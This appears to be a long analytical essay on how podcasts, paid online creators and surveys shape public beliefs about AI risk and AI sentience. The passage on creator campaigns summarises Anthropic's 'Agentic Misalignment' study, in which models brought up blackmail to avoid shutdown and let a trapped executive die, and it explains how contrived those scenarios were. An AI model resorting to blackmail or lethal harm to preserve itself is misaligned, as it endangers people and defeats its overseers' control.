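Some outsiders were right, but a host can't use that to decide which outsider to invite next. If 1,000 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin for each, about one would get all ten right, and that person would impress podcast listeners. To learn anything from an outsider's successes, listeners need to know how many other outsiders made predictions and what this one got wrong.

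Smith also conflated the right to an opinion on war or AI, which everyone has, with a right to three hours on the world's most popular podcast. Nobody is entitled to that time, and Rogan turns away nearly everyone, so he is a gatekeeper whether he wants to be or not. Murray was asking what standard he uses to choose guests. For AI, requiring credentials would keep out some charlatans, but it would not help listeners choose between Hinton and LeCun.

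### Trust in the host

Regular listeners can come to feel that they know a host who has never heard of them. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described such one-sided bonds with broadcasters in 1956, and researchers now call them parasocial relationships. Podcasts seem well suited to creating these bonds because the host talks informally into the listener's ear for hours each week.

The Reuters Institute's *The changing shape and new economics of news podcasting* draws on listening diaries and other tasks completed by 50 regular news podcast users in the United States, Britain and Norway, and on later small-group discussions with some of them. Several preferred video because they could see people's faces and surroundings. One 27-year-old said watching made her feel "more connected to the presenter and guest". Publishers value this closeness because it keeps subscribers from leaving.

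Video also shows a speaker's body language, which audio does not. In Tenney and colleagues' experiment, people who watched a confident man stretch out his arms still preferred him after learning that he had done badly. A guest who looks relaxed on camera for three hours may get the same benefit.

Listeners' attachment to a host could pass to the guest in several ways. The invitation works as a recommendation, and the host usually opens by praising the guest, which is more persuasive than self-praise. If the two then laugh together for an hour, the guest may start to seem like a friend of a friend. The Reuters Institute's interviews can't show how much this changes what people believe, because people can feel close to someone without accepting their forecast. To measure the effect, researchers could play the same interview to the host's followers and to people who have never heard of the host,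 though the two groups would also differ in other ways.

Some of this trust is reasonable if the host is careful. Suppose a listener thinks that 20% of the people who talk about AI in public are reliable on the subject. If a host is three times as likely to book a reliable speaker as an unreliable one, the odds that a guest is reliable rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. If the host books whoever is most entertaining, and reliable people are no more entertaining than anyone else, the probability stays at 20%. A listener can be very fond of either kind of host, so fondness doesn't help the listener tell them apart.

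Surveys suggest that listeners are less credulous than this account implies. Axios' *Americans mostly believe news they hear on podcasts* (2023) reports an older Pew survey in which 87% of people who heard news on podcasts expected it to be mostly accurate. But when Pew asked podcast news listeners in 2025 to compare podcasts with their other sources, 23% trusted podcasts more, 23% trusted them less and 53% saw no difference. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to trust them more (31% to 15%).

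People have limited confidence in the accuracy of even the creators they choose to follow. In the Media Insight Project's survey, only 22% said these creators do extremely or very well at getting the facts right, and 50% said somewhat well. About half also said it was extremely or very important for creators to be open about sponsored content. Yet Net Influencer's *Podcast hosts now twice as influential as social media stars, report finds* describes a survey from Cumulus Media, which has a commercial interest in podcasts, in which 52% of 600 weekly podcast users named podcast hosts as the people whose influence mattered most to them. Even if that figure is right, people can be influenced by hosts whose facts they only partly trust.

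Shared values may matter more than affection. Among people who get news from influencers, 52% of those aged 50 and older told Pew Research Center that a major reason was that they agreed with the influencers' opinions or values, compared with 35% of younger adults. A host who shares the audience's values will probably book many guests who do too. Kahan's experiment suggests that these guests will seem more expert to that audience than to one with different values.

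### Three hours without an objection

A three-hour interview at 150 words a minute runs to 27,000 words, 45 times as long as a 600-word news story. If it contains 100 factual claims and each takes five minutes to check, a listener would need more than eight hours to check them all. Only the host can challenge a claim while the guest is there to answer.

Many hosts rarely challenge their guests. Time describes Rogan's show as a place where comedians, creators and fringe academics have long been able to talk "unchallenged" about subjects from martial arts to vaccines. A friendly conversation is more pleasant to listen to than an argument, and guests with a choice of shows may avoid a host who embarrasses them. The format is also popular because conversations are much cheaper to make than documentary podcasts, which need months of reporting. The Reuters Institute found that production has largely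 shifted from documentaries to conversations.

A host who wants to challenge a guest on AI still needs to know where the guest's argument is weak. Suppose a guest says that a model "tried to escape" during a safety test. A knowledgeable interviewer would ask what instructions the model had, how many times the testers ran the scenario and how often the model behaved this way. An interviewer who didn't know to ask these questions might only express amazement, and the audience would have no reason to think anything was missing.

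A lack of objections probably affects what people believe. In Schmid and colleagues' experiments on vaccine denial, a rebuttal protected viewers better than a warning about false balance. The experiments used short discussions about a made-up disease, so the effect could be larger or smaller when a listener has spent three hours with one speaker.

### Clips

Most people who come across a long interview probably see only a small part of it. Publishers told the Reuters Institute that they use short videos to attract new audiences, and the German weekly *Die Zeit* finds that its video clips often go viral, which audio clips rarely do. Most news videos on TikTok last less than two minutes, about 1% of a three-hour conversation.

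The person who makes the clip will choose the most striking 1%. A careful guest might spend ten minutes explaining that AI could be very dangerous if companies race ahead without regulation, that she is unsure how likely this is, and that several things could prevent it, but "AI could kill everyone" makes a better clip. One of the more useful signs that a speaker is knowledgeable is that her confidence varies, and a clip of her most confident minute removes that sign. News outlets can do the same with a headline, as some did after Amodei discussed machine consciousness on a podcast.

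A self-promoting guest can prepare a few alarming or triumphant sentences that will work well as clips. He can put the necessary qualifications elsewhere in the interview and point to them if anyone complains. People can catch a misleading clip by checking the full recording, but few will.

### An hour at Harvard

A public event at Harvard on March 11, 2026 provides the closest thing to a measurement of how a long interview about AI risk affects its audience. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience did so for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand. One was that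 language models might understand human values fairly well because they learn from human writing.

About 180 people came. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 who completed surveys both before and after, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Those who did had mostly heard less about the subject before:

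| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The median rose from 50% to 70%, much more than the average, but this exaggerates the effect. Respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The change in the average is equivalent to updating on evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, compared with 2.3 for the median.

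Before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject and people who knew little gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the newcomers were more worried. Their confidence also rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. An hour of argument can justify some extra confidence, but the newcomers had heard one side's case from its author and the other side's from a moderator. They couldn't easily tell whether a better-informed opponent would have had stronger replies.

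The numbers are too small to conclude that experts saw through the argument. Only two of the ten moved down. Even if the ten were no different from people who had heard "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of them would move up. They were also experts only by their own account, and the question asked how much they had heard about the arguments, not whether they had worked on AI. They answered it after the event, when their reaction to the talk could have affected how they described themselves.

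Soares had an obvious interest in the result, since he gave the talk, sells the book and co-wrote the paper. The paper reports its limitations and anyone can check its arithmetic, but an independent researcher might have designed the study differently. The study had no control group that heard a different talk or no talk. Some people may have given higher numbers because they had just heard a speaker argue for them, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the remaining group would look more persuadable than the whole audience was. Nobody surveyed the audience again later, so the effect could have faded within weeks.

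The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, so it differed from the general public but was perhaps similar to people who choose a two-hour podcast on the same subject. Kestin probably challenged his guest more than many podcast hosts would, and the audience had no long-standing attachment to him. A popular host who raised no objections might therefore influence listeners more, although people listening while doing chores might pay less attention.

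### What the extra time is good for

Long interviews suit a subject like AI risk, where a speaker's conclusion depends on several steps. Hinton can give his 10–20% estimate of the risk in a 20-second television answer, but in an hour he can also explain when he expects very capable systems, why people might lose control of them and what would change his mind. A listener who disagrees can then say which step they think is wrong, instead of just distrusting the number.

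Podcast users in the Reuters Institute's study liked the depth of long discussions. A 33-year-old American said these gave experts and journalists "the time to break down complex topics". The researchers had recruited regular users, who would be unlikely to keep listening if they found the format shallow. But many people seem to want explanation. 69% of Americans who get news from podcasts at least sometimes listen to ones that explain an issue in depth, compared with 61% for ones that feature hosts' or guests' opinions.

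Long interviews also let speakers make more claims that others can test later, while a one-sentence newspaper quote about extinction gives readers nothing to check. A guest who talks about AI for three hours will probably predict something about next year's models, and anyone can later compare the recording with what happened.

But a bad argument also sounds better when the speaker has time to develop it. Goldman thought a novice could learn something by watching whether each expert answers the other's objections, and a long interview helps with that only if someone raises objections. A host who doesn't know the field could invite a second guest who does. Rogan's episode with Murray and Smith had two guests who disagreed, but they spent much of it arguing about which of them was entitled to an opinion.

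## Paid messages from online creators

In 2026, campaigners on both sides of the AI debate were paying online creators to cover subjects the campaigners had picked. Podcast hosts, by contrast, usually pick their own guests, even if they never challenge them. Some of the campaigners wanted the public to fear superintelligent AI, and others wanted it to support the American companies building AI. A paid video can look much like any other to a creator's followers.

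### From the funder to the viewer

The money often passes through several intermediaries. *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*, a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, traces one payment from Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California. The campaign hired a firm called Group Project, which hired Gutsy Media, which paid a left-wing creator through UnderCurrent, the agency that represents him. He received $21,500. This chain is public because California requires campaigns to report what their contractors pay to others. Federal campaigns don't have to, and American nonprofits that campaign on AI can usually keep even their donors secret.

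| Link in the chain | What happens | What a viewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Donor to campaign group | Someone gives money to change opinions about AI | The donors, if the group is a political committee, but often nothing if it is a nonprofit |
| Campaign group to agency or fellowship | The group sets the budget and the message | Usually nothing |
| Agency or fellowship to creator | The creator gets an offer, and perhaps training or sample lines | Nothing, unless a creator makes the offer public |
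| Creator to viewer | The creator posts a video | That it is an advertisement, if the creator says so, and sometimes who paid |

### Paying for warnings

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, which it calls an extinction risk on its website (*Superintelligent AI*). The videos on its own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried. One paid collaboration with a creator had 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science channel *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million. The titles of its collaborations include "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". View counts don't show whether viewers believed the message.

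The Future of Life Institute (FLI) pays creators too. It started a digital media programme in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. Its application form gave a planned budget of $100,000 a month. One recipient, the science video maker Petr Lebedev, lists his funding on Manifund, a site where people raise money for charitable projects. In *AI safety YouTube channel*, he reports 35,000 from FLI and 120,000 from BlueDot, presumably in dollars. BlueDot runs courses on AI safety, and its money was for three videos promoting them. Lebedev discloses more than the law requires, but few of his viewers are likely to look on Manifund.

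FLI also runs a much larger advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, which has a budget of up to $8 million and calls for stricter regulation of AI. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary on who is making people anxious about AI, describes the campaign's recruitment page for creators. The agency in charge, People First, was looking for builders, teachers, parents and veterans with any number of followers. They would follow a common framework and be paid for each post after 10 to 15 working days. A teacher can describe from experience how chatbots have affected homework, but teaching gives her no knowledge of whether people could control superintelligent AI.

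The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, trains experienced creators for eight weeks. During that time, at least 60% of what its dozen or so fellows posted had to be about AI's effects on society. This could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly covered jobs. Fellows could reach their own conclusions, but they spent their time among people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, and the closing event included a panel on how to talk to the public about an AI catastrophe.

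One of the panellists, Drew Spartz, runs a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. He described a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot brought up blackmail as a way to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched the video at first. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", because of a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

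The detail has a basis in Anthropic's 2025 paper *Agentic Misalignment*, which includes a scenario in which a model can cancel an emergency alert and leave a trapped executive to die. Many models did so, but the scenarios were artificial. As Huxiu points out, some models resorted to blackmail 96% of the time because the researchers had closed off nearly every harmless option. When the model faced no threat of replacement and no conflict with the company's goals, the rate was zero. The video's one-word title leaves this out. The Post's account mentions no sponsor for the video, but 10 million views are enough reason for Spartz to choose the more alarming word without one.

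### Paying for American AI

Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections). In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video with Build American AI's message. Lorenz learned of the campaign when SM4, the agency running it, invited her to take part. Other creators confirmed receiving similar offers.

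The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reprints parts of the WIRED report. An SM4 employee said the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important". In one sample line, a parent has just learned that China might get "personal data from me and my kids" and take American jobs. The line ends, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

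In April, two creators who post about family life made videos on the importance of building AI in the United States. One had 412,000 followers on Instagram. Both labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither said who had paid, so their followers could not tell that it was a group with backers in the AI industry.

Those backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Leading the Future says it has received more than $140 million in donations and pledges, although this covers all its political work, not just creators. The Tech Oversight Project calls the network "OpenAI"-funded in a headline, but Huxiu notes that OpenAI denies that the company itself gave any money. Brockman's personal donation still gives viewers a reason for caution, since he gains if OpenAI does.

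Later accounts of the campaign, including IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, mostly repeat WIRED, so they add little evidence that it happened as described. They can also add mistakes. Huxiu writes that the script included a warning that safety rules would make America lose the race, but the sample line WIRED printed doesn't mention safety rules.

A second investigation found more creators but had weaker proof of payment. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 people on X had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. Many of the articles defended chip sales to China or attacked "AI doomers", and only three urged caution about AI. The links in the posts passed through a tracking address that Model Republic connected to Urban Legend, a marketing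 company that pays creators for clicks and similar actions. Urban Legend declined to comment.

The tracking is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but it does not show who hired the company. One post, however, disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Some of the promoted articles were probably advertisements too, since one site had filed four of the five it published as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". A follower who clicked through to check a creator's claim could therefore have mistaken a second paid message for confirmation. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that often criticises AI companies, but it published its data so others can check the links.

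### Funding, scripting and concealment

In September 2026 the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, known on YouTube for her blunt criticism of other people's research, posted a video about an offer she had turned down. According to Huxiu, an agency offered her a high fee to tell viewers that AI was going to destroy humanity, but would not say where the money came from. Huxiu reports that the agency had already written the script and decided which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. Hossenfelder said that people were also paying for optimism about AI, and that creators rarely disclosed such deals.

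Hossenfelder did not identify the agency, so outsiders can't check the offer. She also benefits from telling the story, since viewers who pay to support her channel want independent judgement. That is no reason to think she invented it, but one offer can't show how common such terms are.

A physics blogger objected that similar offers would be fine for other channels. *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (4gravitons, 2026) compares them to the government and foundation grants that pay for educational children's television. People accept those grants because the programmes teach settled facts and don't claim to investigate anything. Hossenfelder's followers want her own assessment of what is true, so money from an interested party would defeat the purpose. The comparison works for a video on how a language model predicts the next word, but it works badly for one on whether AI will cause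 human extinction, because experts have not settled that question and any answer takes a side.

The blogger assumes that the offer came from effective altruists, while according to Huxiu, the agency kept the funder secret. The two accounts also differ on what was wrong with the offer. A grant to teach people about AI risk only funds a creator. Supplying a finished script and hiding the funder are separate problems.

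Funding can mislead an audience even if every creator is sincere. Suppose 50 creators worry about AI and 50 don't, and each makes one video. If a funder pays for 25 more videos by worried creators, 60% of the videos will be worried ones, although nobody has changed their mind or said anything they don't believe. A viewer who judges creators' opinions by the videos in their feed will overestimate how many creators are worried.

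**Scripting** removes the creator's own judgement. If 40 creators read out one group's script, viewers hear only that group's view, much as when several commentators repeat a single expert. Sample lines leave creators more room, but a creator who uses a line that begins "I just learned" may be claiming a personal discovery they never made.

When creators conceal a payment, viewers can't allow for the payer's interest. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reports that 35% of TikTok influencers in an undercover test agreed to promote election candidates without disclosing the payment. Creators can also conceal where they live. The Times found a woman who posted for campaigns in California, Michigan and Wisconsin from three accounts. She complained about the cost of living "here in Michigan", but records showed that she lived in Missouri.

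Hank Green, who presented the case for concern to a large audience in the sponsored *SciShow* episode, told the Post that he wants viewers to hear a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI companies' hype and a co-writer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote of his own view, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'". His range of guests counts in his favour, but viewers would have been mistaken to take the sponsored episode as a sign that he shared ControlAI's fears.

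Other creators defend taking money from people they agree with. The creator whom Steyer's campaign paid said he turns down offers every day and would have supported the candidates anyway. This may be true, but he also said he was critical of Steyer at first. A creator who comes to agree with a client may not know how much the fee influenced them.

A visible sponsor also causes problems. The animated video discussed in *RA x ControlAI video* ends by asking viewers to support or join ControlAI. One commenter who liked the video thought general advice on what to do about AI risk would have lasted better and been less likely to betray viewers' trust. But viewers can at least tell from the request which group is behind the message and what it wants from them.

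Some groups influence creators without paying them. The French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) says in *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators* that it has advised YouTubers on AI safety, and that one of the resulting videos passed 4 million views. A rule on disclosing payments would not cover free advice, even if the advice changed the script more than a fee would have.

### Whether viewers notice labels

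The research on sponsorship labels mostly concerns products and election candidates, so applying it to AI is an inference. Many people never see the label. In 2016 Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 adults an advertisement written like a news article, and varied the wording and position of the label. Only 17 people, or 7%, recognised it as advertising. The researchers then tracked the eye movements of 60 other people. When the label was in the middle of the article, 90% looked at it, compared with 40% when it was at the top.

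In a video, a label also has to stay on screen long enough. Sophie Boerman, Eva van Reijmersdal and Peter Neijens tested this in 2012 by showing 116 people a television programme containing sponsored material. Some saw a disclosure for three seconds, some for six and some not at all. The six-second disclosure made viewers more critical of the material, which in turn lowered their opinion of the brand. But disclosures of either length also made people more likely to remember the brand, which might suit a campaign meant mainly to get people thinking about AI.

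A 2020 meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and colleagues found the same general pattern across many experiments: disclosure helped people recognise advertising, but lowered their opinion of the brand and the credibility of the message. Creators can regain some of that credibility by explaining why influencers take sponsorship. Carolina Stubb and colleagues found in 2019 that this made an influencer seem more credible than simply disclosing the sponsorship did, even though the explanation gives no evidence that the message is true.

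Naming the payer also seems to matter. In 2013 Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people a real attack advertisement by an outside political group. Those who also saw information about the group's donors supported the attacked candidate more. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found in 2015 that an attack worked better when it came from an unknown group than from a rival candidate, and that revealing the group's donors removed this advantage. If AI campaigns work similarly, the label "advertisement" alone leaves out the most useful fact, which is who is paying. Even "paid for by Build American AI" might not help much, because the name sounds patriotic and few viewers would know who funds the group.

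A label may have less effect when viewers feel they know the creator. Shaka Smith, an influencer with more than 700,000 followers, began a video for Steyer with the words "This is an ad". Smith says in *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters* (Austin, 2026) that the video had an effect and that only a few followers objected, because "they kind of trust my voice". He is judging his own success, so this is weak evidence. Smith himself had looked into Steyer on the advice of a trusted friend, whom the campaign had also paid to post.

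### What creators have to disclose

If an AI company pays an American creator to praise its chatbot, the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising, requires the creator to disclose the payment. The Commission makes an exception for political messages, so a creator who is paid to say that America must build AI faster, or must ban superintelligence, probably doesn't have to disclose it.

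The Federal Election Commission has considered rules for social media several times but has never adopted one requiring influencers to disclose payments. The New York Times counted four states with such requirements, while Austin counts two, California and Texas. The state rules do not apply to federal races.

California passed its law in 2023, but the state's campaign watchdog has to ask a court to order a disclosure, which can take months, and by then the election may be over. In August 2026 legislators were considering a bill to let the watchdog impose fines of up to $5,000 per violation, the price of one Build American AI video. Some small creators worried about legal costs. In 2024 Texas's ethics regulator adopted a rule requiring a disclaimer on political advertising that creators are paid to post.

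A platform's own rules can give creators a reason to make disclosures harder to see. TikTok bans paid political content, including posts by creators. One influencer told the Times that he and a candidate's campaign agreed to disclose his $22,000 fee in the comments so that TikTok would not remove the video. In seven cases involving that campaign, the disclosure appeared only in a hidden section for comments that TikTok had flagged as possibly offensive.

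Members of Congress have proposed federal rules, including a bill that Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced in June 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the bill would require anyone paid by a candidate or political committee to disclose the payment, though Takano concedes that campaigns could still hide payments by routing them through layers of contractors. The bill also might not cover much of the AI debate, because ControlAI, FLI and Build American AI are nonprofits, and a video can frighten people about extinction or about China without mentioning a candidate.

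## How media claims shape beliefs about AI sentience

AI sentience is probably harder for laypeople to judge than the risk of extinction from AI, because they can ask today's chatbots whether they have feelings, and the answer is one more claim they can't check. This problem doesn't arise with the superintelligent machine that a sponsored video warns about, which nobody can examine because it does not exist yet.

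### Why asking the chatbot doesn't help

Scientists have no accepted test for consciousness because they have no accepted theory of it. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) argues that, as a result, we can't yet tell whether AI can be conscious. The leading theories link consciousness to different features of the brain, so an AI system could be conscious according to one theory but not another. A large project that tested two of these theories against each other produced mixed results. Researchers don't even agree on when consciousness starts in humans, with answers ranging from early pregnancy to after birth.

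People usually find out what others feel by asking them. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so a model can produce them whether or not it feels anything. Comșa notes that models sometimes generate text saying they have read a passage aloud to check how it flows, which they cannot do.

AI companies also train their models in how to answer questions about themselves. In March 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered "Are you conscious?" with a plain no. According to Landymore in *Anthropic CEO Says Company No Longer Sure Whether Claude Is Conscious*, Anthropic had reported a month earlier that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would give itself a 15–20% chance of being conscious. The difference may only reflect how each company trained its model. If Google's training would make a model say no whether or not it was conscious, the answer has a likelihood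 ratio of 1, meaning it is not evidence either way. The same is true if a model has been trained to sound unsure whether or not it is conscious.

Comșa works for Google DeepMind, which has a stake in how people see its models. But the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is just as pessimistic in a book also called *AI and Consciousness*. He argues that "all is fog" and that neither experts nor society as a whole knows the answer.

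Some features of a chatbot's conversation can persuade people that it is conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a chatbot's reflections on its own thinking and expressions of emotion did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. Phrases such as "I might be wrong" also make a chatbot seem conscious, according to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, and the company that trains the chatbot can make them more or less common. But the same cue made a chatbot seem more conscious to some respondents and less conscious to others.

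### Why the surveys seem to conflict

The University of Waterloo announced in a press release that two-thirds of people surveyed thought tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 Americans, and Colombatto said that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality".

Other researchers found much less belief in AI sentience. In the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, 18.8% of American adults said some existing AI was sentient, 42.2% said none was and 39.0% were not sure (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). Ladak and Caviola (2025), in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, asked people to imagine future systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans. On average, participants thought even the most advanced of these were only about as conscious as an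 ant.

Much of the conflict comes from the answers people could choose. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, a follow-up to the Waterloo study, participants rated ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). If the original study used the same scale, as seems likely, the two-thirds probably include everyone who chose a number above 1. That group might include someone who chose 5 because they were nearly certain that ChatGPT feels nothing.

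Suppose 100 people use this scale, and 33 of them choose 1, 50 choose 20 and 17 choose 80. The average is:

(33 × 1 + 50 × 20 + 17 × 80) ÷ 100 = 23.9

A journalist could accurately report that 67% of these respondents see some consciousness in ChatGPT, that 17% lean towards thinking it is conscious, or that the average rating is a low 24 out of 100. Someone who read these figures in three separate articles would probably think they came from conflicting surveys.

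The AIMS results look more like the Waterloo results if one counts everyone who did not answer "no". In 2023, that group was 57.8% of respondents, most of whom were not sure.

The choice of words also matters. "Sentience" often means the capacity for good or bad feelings, while consciousness can include neutral experiences. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) gives the example of seeing a white wall. Some survey questions also combine two different experiences. When the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed people in more than 70 countries, 36.3% said they had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Someone who once felt that a chatbot understood their feelings about a bad day at work could answer yes without believing that it was conscious.

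The way researchers recruit people makes a further difference. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the AIMS questions to a nationally representative sample and to people from Prolific, a website that many researchers use to find participants. The Prolific group was less likely to think that sentient AI already existed. The newest AIMS figures, from November 2026, appear in Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), and they are close to the earlier ones:

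| Source | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Waterloo | 300 Americans | How conscious is ChatGPT? | About 67% saw at least some consciousness |
| Anthis and colleagues | 1,169 American adults, 2023 | Is any current AI sentient? | 19% yes, 42% no, 39% not sure |
| Pauketat and colleagues | 1,099 American adults, 2024 | Is any current AI sentient? | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
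| Pauketat and colleagues | 1,510 Americans on Prolific, 2024 | Is any current AI sentient? | 11% yes, 64% no, 25% not sure |
| Sentience Institute | 1,344 American adults, 2026 | Is any current AI sentient? | About 17% yes |
| CIP | People in over 70 countries | Has an AI ever understood your emotions or seemed conscious? | 36% yes |
| Ladak and Caviola | 3,455 people in five experiments | How conscious would this imagined AI be? | On average, about as conscious as an ant |

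Accounts of the Waterloo result tend to make it sound stronger. Comșa describes it fairly carefully, saying that a majority were willing to attribute "some possibility" of consciousness to language models. Live Science's headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, presents that possibility as a belief, though the article adds that laypeople do not understand the scientific term as a neuroscientist would. Peters writes in an academic paper that most participants claimed ChatGPT was conscious.

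Peters also gives a reason to doubt that survey answers always express beliefs. He lists ten attitudes that people could have when they say "ChatGPT is conscious". Some may say it because it seems to be the expected answer, or to show loyalty to a group of AI enthusiasts. Others may be playing along, as they would with a cartoon character, or treating the chatbot as conscious as a precaution. Only some of the ten attitudes are beliefs, and a one-question survey can't distinguish among them.

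It is also unclear whether using chatbots makes people more likely to think of them as conscious. In the Waterloo study, more frequent users of ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to it, but people who already feel that a chatbot has a mind may enjoy talking to it more. In Pauketat and colleagues' survey, the Prolific group was more sceptical than the representative sample, even though more of its members had talked with an AI or robot (64%, compared with 29%).

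### What AI researchers think

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, put the same questions to 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and to 825 American adults. They defined subjective experience broadly, so that it covered perceiving things as well as feeling pleasure or pain. These are the median estimates of the chance that an AI system with subjective experience exists, from May 2024:

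| | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Already in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

A reporter could fairly write that most AI researchers thought sentience very unlikely in present systems. But the researchers' mean estimate for 2024 was about 12%, so some must have given much higher estimates. The survey is also more than two years old, and companies have released far more capable models since. The researchers' own forecasts imply that the answer should change over time.

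These researchers had published on machine learning but had not necessarily studied consciousness, so many were judging outside their field. They seem to have known this, since on average they were only "somewhat confident" in their forecasts. Both groups thought that identifying sentience in an AI would require neuroscientists, psychologists and ethicists as well as AI researchers. The median respondent in each group gave a 60% chance that people would be able to tell whether an AI was sentient.

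The public and the researchers differed on which tasks require sentience. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Most researchers did not think so for any of the tasks on the list. A story about a chatbot that counsels patients may therefore lead some readers to conclude that it has feelings, even if nobody in the story mentions them.

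### Experiments on what people hear

A few experiments have tested whether media claims change beliefs, which surveys can't show. In Ladak and Caviola's experiments, people rated an imagined AI as more conscious when they read that experts had endorsed its consciousness. Ratings also rose if the participant had formed an emotional connection with the AI, if it had a body, or if it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. They rose most when a human had gradually turned into the AI and kept their memories.

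This is the most direct evidence that expert claims can affect beliefs about AI sentience. However, the participants imagined both the machine and meeting it, which is different from reading a news story. Real experts also contradict each other, and audiences may accept only those who share their values, as Kahan's participants did on climate change.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, used descriptions of existing systems. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three videos, each less than five minutes long. One video explained language models as machines, describing how they generate text. Another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third as potential companions with intentions of their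 own. All three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

Participants then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. The researchers sorted these into three groups, and also asked how human-like the models seemed. These are the average ratings out of 7:

| | Companion video | Other videos or none |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
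| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were doing more than repeating what they had heard. But even after the video, the average emotional rating had moved only from 1.6 to 2.2 out of 7, which is far from believing that a chatbot is sentient.

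Watching any of the videos made people about half a point more confident in their ratings. The machine video and the companion video gave conflicting accounts of what language models are, so some of that confidence must have been misplaced.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, including free will and self-awareness. The companion video had much the same effect. This time participants also answered factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, whose answers were sometimes wrong or self-contradictory. People who had seen the companion video agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who had seen no video, so attributing more of a mind to AI did not noticeably change how far people relied on it. Using Theta first lowered companion viewers' ratings of language models'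 cognitive capacities from 5.83 to 5.41, so seeing an AI make mistakes can apparently undo part of the video's effect.

The machine video had a small benefit. People who watched it accepted Theta's answer 57% of the time when Theta contradicted itself, compared with 62% for all participants.

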